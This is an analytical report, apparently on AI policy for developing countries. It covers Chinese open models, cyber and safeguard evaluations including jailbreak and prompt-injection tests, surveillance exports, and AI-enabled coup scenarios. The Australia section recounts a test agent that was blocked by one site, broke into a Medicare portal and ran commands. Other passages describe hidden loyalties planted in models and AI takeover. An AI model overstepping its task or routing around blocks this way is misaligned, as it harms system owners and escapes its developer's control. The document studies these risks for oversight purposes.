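Khalid claims that Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of global AI use by late 2025, and that 80% of the open-source AI start-ups in leading investors' portfolios build on them. He gives no method for either figure, and the second excludes start-ups that use closed models. He also reports that Chinese developers have overtaken American ones in downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file every night and a ministry may serve thousands of people from a single download.

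None of these figures measures how much people in Africa, South and South-East Asia or Latin America use Chinese models, and neither do OpenRouter's traffic data or the World Bank's count of chatbot users in developing countries. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. But the count is not limited to Chinese models, and GitHub linked the surge to open AI tools only indirectly.

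The strongest regional evidence comes from a few named projects. Sunflower in Uganda and NurAI in Malaysia show that developers there found Chinese models good enough to build on, but they do not show how many people use the results. A survey of what hospitals, banks and ministries have installed would be more informative than any of the global totals.

Such a survey would also need to ask where the model runs. Someone who uses DeepSeek through the company's own app has only hosted access. The published weights still help that person a little, because another company can offer the same model if DeepSeek withdraws it.

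### How far they lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model on a set of benchmarks, then counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The difference in scores was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

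AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

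The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has found both longer and shorter lags. In May, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December, and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February.

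| Tester and date | Open model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, average | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January, average | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
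| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview scored 90%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 80%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can end up in its training data, so public tests probably understate the lag. PortBench may also be harder, which would widen the gap between the scores.

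All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, and matching today's best closed model may take longer. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 reached a score of 51 on one widely used index 3.4 months after a closed model did, but by then Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI likewise warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview made in April.

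On one test, an open model nearly matched Mythos within about four months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in Anthropic's test it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic had expected other companies to need at least six months. Every lag in the table is also shorter than the roughly eleven months at which wider access became the safer policy in the leak-and-repair example, though that example used invented inputs.

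### What the safety tests found

CAISI and UK AISI both use ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% in CAISI's July tests. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

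The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts and completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations, including many clinics and local governments in poorer countries.

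The results for safeguards were mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them even when the testers used published tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weaker safeguards but does not show that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

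CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. This is a risk for a ministry that wants a model to sort its mail. GLM-5.2 resisted all the published attacks that CAISI tried. Against attacks tailored to each model, it resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the American ones.

GLM-5.3 is more capable and appears no safer. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, and refused none of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,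 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's results are consistent with theirs.

Anyone who has the model's weights can remove even good safeguards, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of what a determined person could get from the model.

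Importing countries can read these evaluations for free, but they depend on the American and British governments to publish them promptly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government did not release the results for months. Two governments published the Kimi K3 findings a week after its launch.

Less information is available from China. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. A bank in Jakarta that relied on the list would now have to wait for the Chinese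 state to publish new findings.

### China's wider offer

The Chinese government presents open models as part of a programme for developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping these countries build AI capacity. A year later China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for cooperation on infrastructure, training and open-source technology. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Neither the resolution nor the plan commits China to supplying a specific number of chips or training places.

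China has mostly delivered finished technology. An Aspen Digital analysis published early in President Trump's second term lists cloud services, data centres and ready-made software for governments, including surveillance equipment. It also mentions research hubs and training programmes but does not say how many people they have trained. Aspen Digital argues that this approach makes countries dependent on Chinese suppliers, gives Chinese companies access to sensitive data and does little to develop local AI industries.

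The criticism is fair for a government that buys a complete Chinese system, and it applies equally to the packages in the American export programme. It is weaker for a government that uses only the model weights. Uganda could adapt Qwen without buying a Chinese data centre, and can run the result on any suitable machine. The most useful training for such a country would teach engineers to host, adapt and test models, because they would still need those skills if the country later changed suppliers.

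### Whether denial still works

Western countries can still limit a country's use of AI by denying it chips, although some people argue that Chinese open models make Western denial pointless. Running published weights requires hardware, so a country that cannot get chips gains little from a free copy of Kimi K3. The same is true of a criminal group, unless it can rent chips.

The argument is much stronger for models a few months behind the frontier. Once an equally capable open model exists, withholding the closed one protects nobody. It also does less harm to the defenders who are shut out, because they can use the open model too. A bank in Lagos that cannot get Mythos can look for flaws with GLM-5.3, but attackers get GLM-5.3 on the same day, so the bank loses the head start that Mythos would have given it.

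Denying attackers access to frontier models still delays them by several months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, training one model on another's answers, explains Kimi K3's weak cyber results. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, providers of closed models could lengthen the delay by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk.

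### Whether open weights add the most misuse risk

Others claim that open weights are the largest single source of added misuse risk. The best evidence is a comparison of safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, the protections on Opus 5.5 stopped all 50 attempted attacks by a user without special approval, whereas GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attacks. An unskilled criminal may therefore get more help from the weaker open model than from the stronger closed one. AISI also estimated that a full attempt on a simulated network cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2.

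Open models can also give defenders less time to install updates. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. Many organisations in poorer countries take months to update, so they will be exposed for much longer than Firefox's developers intended.

Known incidents do not clearly support the claim. The hackers who attacked Mexican agencies used Claude, a hosted model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal involved. But this record is skewed toward hosted models, because their providers can detect misuse, while nobody sees what a criminal does with an open model on a private computer.

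Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during that break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. His objection is particularly strong for hospitals in low-income countries and much weaker for a technology company like Hugging Face.

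The claim is plausible for cyberattacks when an open release is clearly more capable than every earlier one. A later model of similar strength adds little for attackers, who already have the first. For pathogens, the evidence is too limited to rank open weights against other sources of risk, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

### Releasing weights in stages

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how widely to release each model based on its assessed risks, rather than simply choosing between open and closed, and to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage those risks. One rule for all open models would be crude because the models differ so much in size. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Under their approach, developers could immediately release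 a small model that translates farm advice, but delay or withhold the release of a model that builds cyberattacks.

Z.ai tried a mild version of this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer their strongest cyber tools only to registered organisations, with no date for a general release.

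Two weeks is enough time to test a model but not to repair much software. After six months, software developers had released patches for only about 7% of the flaws found through Project Glasswing and Anthropic's own scans. A delay of several months would allow more repairs, but a commercial developer's rival might publish an equally capable model first. Importing countries would also wait longer for the model, unless the developer included their response teams among its vetted partners.

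The lack of shared standards is a harder problem. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar after minimal testing. Licence terms do not fill this gap, as Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. The White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models.

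Outsiders can at least test a model between its launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported on 23 July that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, and no international rule required it to fix the safeguards first.

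## Surveillance exports and the entrenchment of governments

Governments also import AI to watch their own people. A president who can find opponents before they organise may stay in office longer, and a lasting seizure of power could amount to a global catastrophe. There is good evidence that some governments use imported technology against opponents, but weaker evidence that it keeps them in power. The claim that this could lead to a global catastrophe rests almost entirely on argument.

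### Uganda and Zambia

In December 2018 six Ugandan police officers spent days trying to break into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Bobi Wine, a pop star and member of parliament who was drawing large crowds against President Yoweri Museveni. The police had tapped his phone calls but could not follow his street slang, and their spyware failed to get into the accounts. According to Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) in the Wall Street Journal, they then asked Huawei engineers working in their offices for help, and the engineers got in within two days. The police found the names of 11 lawmakers whom Wine planned to bring on stage at a concert, and arrested dozens of organisers and guests.

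In Zambia, security officials told the Journal that two Huawei experts had located a group of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and had stayed in touch with the police sent to arrest them. Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 staff at the data centre that housed the government's cyber unit.

Huawei denied the whole account, saying it had neither the contracts nor the capabilities for such work. Both governments also denied it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. The reporters relied heavily on unnamed officials, but they also saw Ugandan police documents that named the engineers. Zambia's ruling party had boasted on Facebook that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down, which makes a flat denial hard to accept. The reporters found no evidence of spying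 for Beijing, and none that Huawei's executives in China knew what their staff were doing.

Uganda's surveillance tools came from several countries. Its agents had earlier planted FinFisher, spyware from an Anglo-German company, in the Wi-Fi of Kampala hotels. In 2017 the security services received spyware modelled on Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, and five Israeli government technicians trained them to use it. In 2018 Museveni agreed to pay Huawei $126 million for a camera network, and the British bank Standard Chartered lent $104 million of that. Uganda would still have had its spyware without Huawei, though it would have lost its most skilled helpers.

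### Who buys, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals in facial recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, drawn from company announcements and news reports. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which leaves out many low-income countries.

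| Average deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From all suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems overall, partly because they tend to be richer. But after adjusting for importers' economic size and distance, and for China's trade in other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be between 2 and 42 points. They found no such pattern in American sales.

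Autocracies and weak democracies also tended to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year, or nearly 10 points after further adjustments. These results are of borderline statistical significance, but there was no similar rise in the preceding years, in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States, which makes coincidence less likely. The measure of unrest counts news reports of threats and public disapproval as well as protests and violence, so it only loosely indicates how endangered a government felt.

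Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused the decline, since a government seeking more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Imports of Chinese weapons rose in the same years. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less certain, so why a government buys the technology may matter more than which country sells it.

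Only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. This is the study's most direct evidence of entrenchment, but it is weak, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 11% of the time if the purchases had no effect.

The data also record deals but not how buyers used the technology. A German company's security system for a bridge counts as one deal, as does a police camera network covering a capital city. Secret contracts are missing.

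Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring an effect. They examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, using countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened without them. They found that Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online censorship and punishment of people for their posts in autocracies, but had none of these effects in democracies. Most of the money went to telecoms networks, so this is evidence about digital technology in general more than about AI. The same pattern could also appear if governments were already planning crackdowns when they ordered the technology.

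Unlike Beraja and colleagues, Carter and Carter found no sign that China favoured autocracies once they accounted for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. Huawei's cheap networks appeal to any poor country with many people to connect, whereas democracies have less use for facial recognition. Preliminary results in *Importing networked control*, a conference paper on African states from 2014 to 2023, link technology imports from China to more spyware but fewer internet shutdowns. The shutdown result conflicts with Carter and Carter's, though both studies suggest that governments use the imports to monitor people.

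Not every customer's experience matches Uganda's. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, describes research on Ethiopia that found little or no evidence that China trained local officials in surveillance, or that the government turned to China because other countries would not sell to it.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Cameras and spyware still need officers to run them, and officers can refuse orders, warn the targets or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power with almost no human support.

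AI could make a coup easier in several ways. A head of state might insist during a crisis that military AI follow his orders, without anyone settling what it should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into a model, which could then pass it on to the models it helps to develop, including ones that armies buy. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack military systems or design weapons. Automating only part of an army could be enough to create this risk, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

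All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Models have since become much better at breaking into software, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

Mass surveillance by AI needs much less progress. Suppose a government can already collect the messages of a million people who each send 50 a day. If an officer can read 300 an hour for eight hours a day, reading them all would take about 21,000 officers. At 20 tokens per message, a model would have to read a billion tokens a day. At $8 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for input to Mythos 5.2, that would cost $8,000 a day, or $2.9 million a year, and a cheap open model would cost far less. The message numbers are invented, but even with a tenfold error the cost would be well below the price of Uganda's cameras. The model would misread many messages, especially slang, but the government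 would not need 21,000 officers, whom no ruler could trust to keep the programme secret.

### Whether importing countries would come first

Some people who worry about such coups expect the first ones in countries that import frontier AI. They argue that developers set limits on use with their own country's law and politics in mind, so a model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might help with one elsewhere. When Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over mass surveillance, for example, it insisted on protection for Americans but not for foreigners. A foreign company or government might also help a friendly faction take power in return for minerals or access to a market. The usual precedent is Guatemala, where the United States helped overthrow the elected president in 1954 after his land reform took land from United Fruit, an American company.

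The Guatemalan case is evidence that a foreign patron may have both the motive and the means to install a government, but it is weak evidence about AI because the plotters succeeded without it. Some companies also set limits based on the customer rather than on the company's home country. Among the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, IBM has barred sales to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments and Google to governments. Researchers could test the claim about models directly by giving a model the same request, set once in the United States and once in Uganda, and comparing how often it refuses.

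Which countries are most exposed to AI-enabled coups also depends on how capable the AI has to be. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as models like Mythos spread, a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. If that is enough for a coup, countries with weak cyber defences and divided armies are the most exposed. If a coup needs an automated army, the United States and China will probably face the danger first. Coups are already rarer in established democracies, so an early AI-assisted coup in a poorer country would not by itself show that the limits AI developers set were to blame.

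### From one country to the world

A dictatorship in one importing country is a disaster for its people but not a global catastrophe, though it could become part of one if other governments copied it. In 2017 Huawei executives advised Ugandan officials to look at Algeria's surveillance system, according to Parkinson and colleagues. The officials visited Algiers, discussed hacking opposition figures and arranged for Algerian advisers to help with Uganda's own system. Huawei says it never sold its "safe city" package in Algeria. But copying another government's surveillance is much easier than staying in power. Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, fell from power in April 2019, and Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost an election in 2021.

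Client governments might also form a bloc that votes with its supplier and gives it minerals or military bases. This is still conjecture, and the Cold War suggests that such blocs can break up. Carter and Carter point out that many autocrats of that period relied on money from Washington or Moscow, and had to allow democratic reforms when the rivalry ended and they lost their leverage. A bloc held together by AI could last longer if its rulers no longer needed their own people's cooperation, but they would still need a supplier.

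The most serious claim about entrenchment is Forethought's argument that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. Forethought also argues that a coup in the country with the best AI could let its leaders control the rest of the world. Leaders of an importing country would have no comparable reach. They could not even make their own rule permanent with hosted models, because the provider can switch them off, and with open weights they would still need foreign chips. An importing country is therefore most likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through a supplier, which might learn there how to automate repression and then use the method at home.

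Another possible route is loss of control. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take over. No government has yet given an AI system nearly that much authority.

### What could limit the danger

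Many governments struggle to use the surveillance tools they buy. Carter and Carter cite research on several that had this difficulty with imported tools of digital repression, and suggest it may be why Huawei sends staff with its equipment. Uganda's police had spyware but still needed Huawei's engineers to use it. This difficulty will probably lessen, because an AI system that can break into accounts by itself would replace the foreign technician and some local officers. A government would still need reliable records and a police force that acts on what the system finds.

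Suppliers can withdraw their help or refuse to sell. Ugandan officials said that Huawei's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the Journal sent the company questions, so publicity may have had some effect. One company's refusal has less effect when others will sell. American companies' bans do not explain China's larger share of sales to autocracies, because Beraja and colleagues found much the same pattern in deals made before the first ban in 2018.

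Competition between suppliers makes it harder for any one foreign patron to control a government. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup. That would protect an importing country from a disloyal supplier, but not from a president whose orders all the systems openly follow.

Protection against surveillance by a president has to come from inside the country. Costa Rica is the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei's transfers, and in 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from across the government. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, senior officials resigned, and he closed the unit.

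## Safety testing in countries that import their models

When a government imports an AI model, the developer does most of the safety work, including testing the model, building its safeguards and responding when something goes wrong. This saves the government a lot of money, but it has to take much of the work on trust. India has set up an AI safety institute and Kenya has joined an international network that tests models together, but they have published few results so far. In 2026 Australia, which is far richer than either, went almost three months without knowing that an American company's AI had broken into a government website.

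### What comes with the model

If Ghana's health ministry buys hosted access to an American model, the price includes the company's safeguards, its monitoring for misuse and any later fixes, such as the new filter Anthropic added to Fable 5.

The ministry doesn't get the weights, the training data or most of the company's internal test results. Developers publish summaries of their tests but choose what to include. Ghanaian officials may be unable to find out whether anyone tested the model in Twi, or whether last week's update made it more likely to reveal a patient's details. They can question the model and judge the answers, which catches common failures but not rare ones. If a failure appears once in 10,000 conversations, they would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and a busy national health service could hold that many in a week.

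With an open-weight model, the ministry's engineers can examine the weights and test as often as they like, and the model won't change unless they change it. But the developer usually keeps the training data secret. The ministry also has to maintain the safeguards itself, so it has more need to test.

### India's institute and Kenya's place in the network

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub working with universities, research institutes and companies, which take on individual projects. This suits a country with many languages and strong universities, since a partner in Hyderabad can judge answers in Telugu better than an office in Delhi. India's Press Information Bureau lists the institute among the new bodies in the national AI governance guidelines of February 2026. A month later the government magazine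 New India Samachar (2026) described it as working to build safety and trust, with tools and frameworks still in development.

The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission. Shine's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network* puts the mission's budget at about 10,000 crore rupees over five years, or somewhat more than $1 billion, which also has to pay for computing infrastructure, start-ups, training and Indian models. None of these accounts gives the institute's own budget or staff, or mentions a published test of a foreign frontier model. CERT-In's work with Mythos tests Indian software rather than the model itself.

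Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, its technology envoy, represented the country. According to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Kenya was the only African member. It was also the only member below the World Bank's high-income threshold.

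The network's reports credit work to "Kenya AISI", but no account describes an institute with its own budget and permanent staff. On 30 June 2026, Kenya's Cabinet created a standing committee on AI to steer national strategy, coordinate policy and put safeguards in place, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's other tasks include jobs, growth and better public services, so safety will have to compete for its attention.

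The International Science Council (2026) reports that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Most of the country's money for AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A laboratory may hesitate to publish bad safety test results about a company that pays its salaries, though there is no sign that this has happened in Kenya.

### The same tests in ten languages

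Kenya's main published contribution is to a joint test of whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Telugu was one of the ten languages tested, but India did not take part, so other countries' institutes had to judge the Telugu answers.

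The testers used 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse everything. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Malay, though they translated only part of the set into a few of these. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

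The human judges accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though no language fell more than about 10 to 15% behind, and English did worse on privacy. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. Japanese and Korean are the languages of rich countries with large technology industries, so poverty is not the only reason for a gap.

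Kiswahili stood out because the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category. Every category had at least 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, chance alone can move the difference between two scores by about ten points, so a gap of 31 is almost certainly real. A Kenyan bank choosing between these models on their English results would have missed this gap.

The Kenyan testers also found faults that a score does not capture. The models often answered in a mixture of Kiswahili and English, repeated the question or answered a different one. The models clearly refused some prompts in English, but in Kiswahili they gave part of the forbidden answer before refusing.

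The results also suggest that a country could miss harmful answers if it saves money by having one model judge another. In Japanese, human judges checked 800 answers on crime, privacy and intellectual property and found 111 unacceptable. The judging model had accepted 59 of those 111. It often accepted answers because they opened with a warning, even if harmful advice followed. In six of the ten languages, the judging model and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers.

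Local testers also notice when a question makes no sense. One prompt was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

These results are fairly weak evidence about today's models. The institutes finished testing by February 2025, used two models that are now well behind the frontier, and generally ran the tests once per language with few human judges. The judges could also see which model had answered and what the automated judge had decided, which may have influenced them. Developers may have narrowed the gaps since then.

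The prompts also dealt with ordinary crime rather than pathogens or attacks on power grids. If a similar gap exists for those subjects, it matters outside East Africa too, because anyone can use the model in Kiswahili. Kenyan testing is therefore useful to the developer's own country too.

### What financial authorities know about AI in banks

Besides testing AI models, a government overseeing them needs to know where they are used, so that it can tell which services would fail if one of them did. The best data on this come from finance. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell them AI, and 130 central banks and other authorities between October 2025 and January 2026.

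Of the 615 respondents who named the models they used, 423 (69%) used OpenAI's. Respondents could name several developers, and many did, so those 423 did not all necessarily "rely on" OpenAI, as some readers have assumed. More than half the financial firms also used Google's models, and about a third used Anthropic's. A bank that already pays for two models can switch more easily than one might assume from the 69% figure, provided it has tested the second model on the same work.

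Only two in ten authorities reported advanced use of AI, meaning use beyond trials. The share was 33% in high-income countries and 10% in low- and middle-income ones, or about eight of the 79 that answered. A quarter of all authorities used no general-purpose model, compared with 5% of the firms.

An authority can supervise a bank's AI without using much AI itself, so the lack of data on how the industry uses AI is more worrying. Only 24% of authorities collect this data, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). If OpenAI's service failed tomorrow, most central banks could not quickly list the affected banks and would have to telephone banks to find out.

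The survey was voluntary, respondents assessed themselves, and small firms and AI enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The share of banks using OpenAI may therefore be lower than the survey suggests, and the authorities' position may be worse if those with the least to report did not answer.

### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing one of its agents, an AI system that can carry out a task over many steps, by asking it to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When one health agency's website blocked its access to some data, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server, then read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

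Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
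| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to search old test records. It told ITPro that it had spent the following month "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

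OpenAI was running the agent in its own research, and the agent could have tried any government website in the world. Australia would have been just as exposed if it had used no foreign AI. The breach is therefore evidence about how governments learn of accidents at AI companies, more than about dependence in the strict sense.

The incident did little damage, but it was a small loss of control because the agent took actions its developer did not intend, and nobody noticed for almost two months. A more capable agent that got into a hospital network or a dam's control system could do a great deal of harm in that time.

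The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. They include compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time and a regulator that can evaluate models independently, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The reporting deadline is still undecided. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less inclined to wait until their lawyers are certain. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

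### What a poorer government could have asked for

If the portal had belonged to Zambia, its government could have asked OpenAI for technical details of the flaw, records of what the agent did, and a list of any other Zambian websites OpenAI's agents had entered. OpenAI would probably have provided some of this, since it offered Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email.

Zambia could not have forced OpenAI to disclose such a breach, but in June neither could Australia. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, published by Computertrends, notes that AI companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Kenya's data protection law would probably not have required disclosure either, because the portal held statistics and internal files rather than personal records. Australia still has much more leverage over OpenAI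 than Zambia does. Prime Minister Albanese could complain directly to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then announce a law that OpenAI will have to obey to keep doing business in a rich market.

Zambia might also have missed OpenAI's email. In Australia, it sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff check daily, and a 24-hour security centre then helped confirm the flaw. Many ministries in poorer countries have no such inbox, and most low-income countries have no recognised response team to contact instead.

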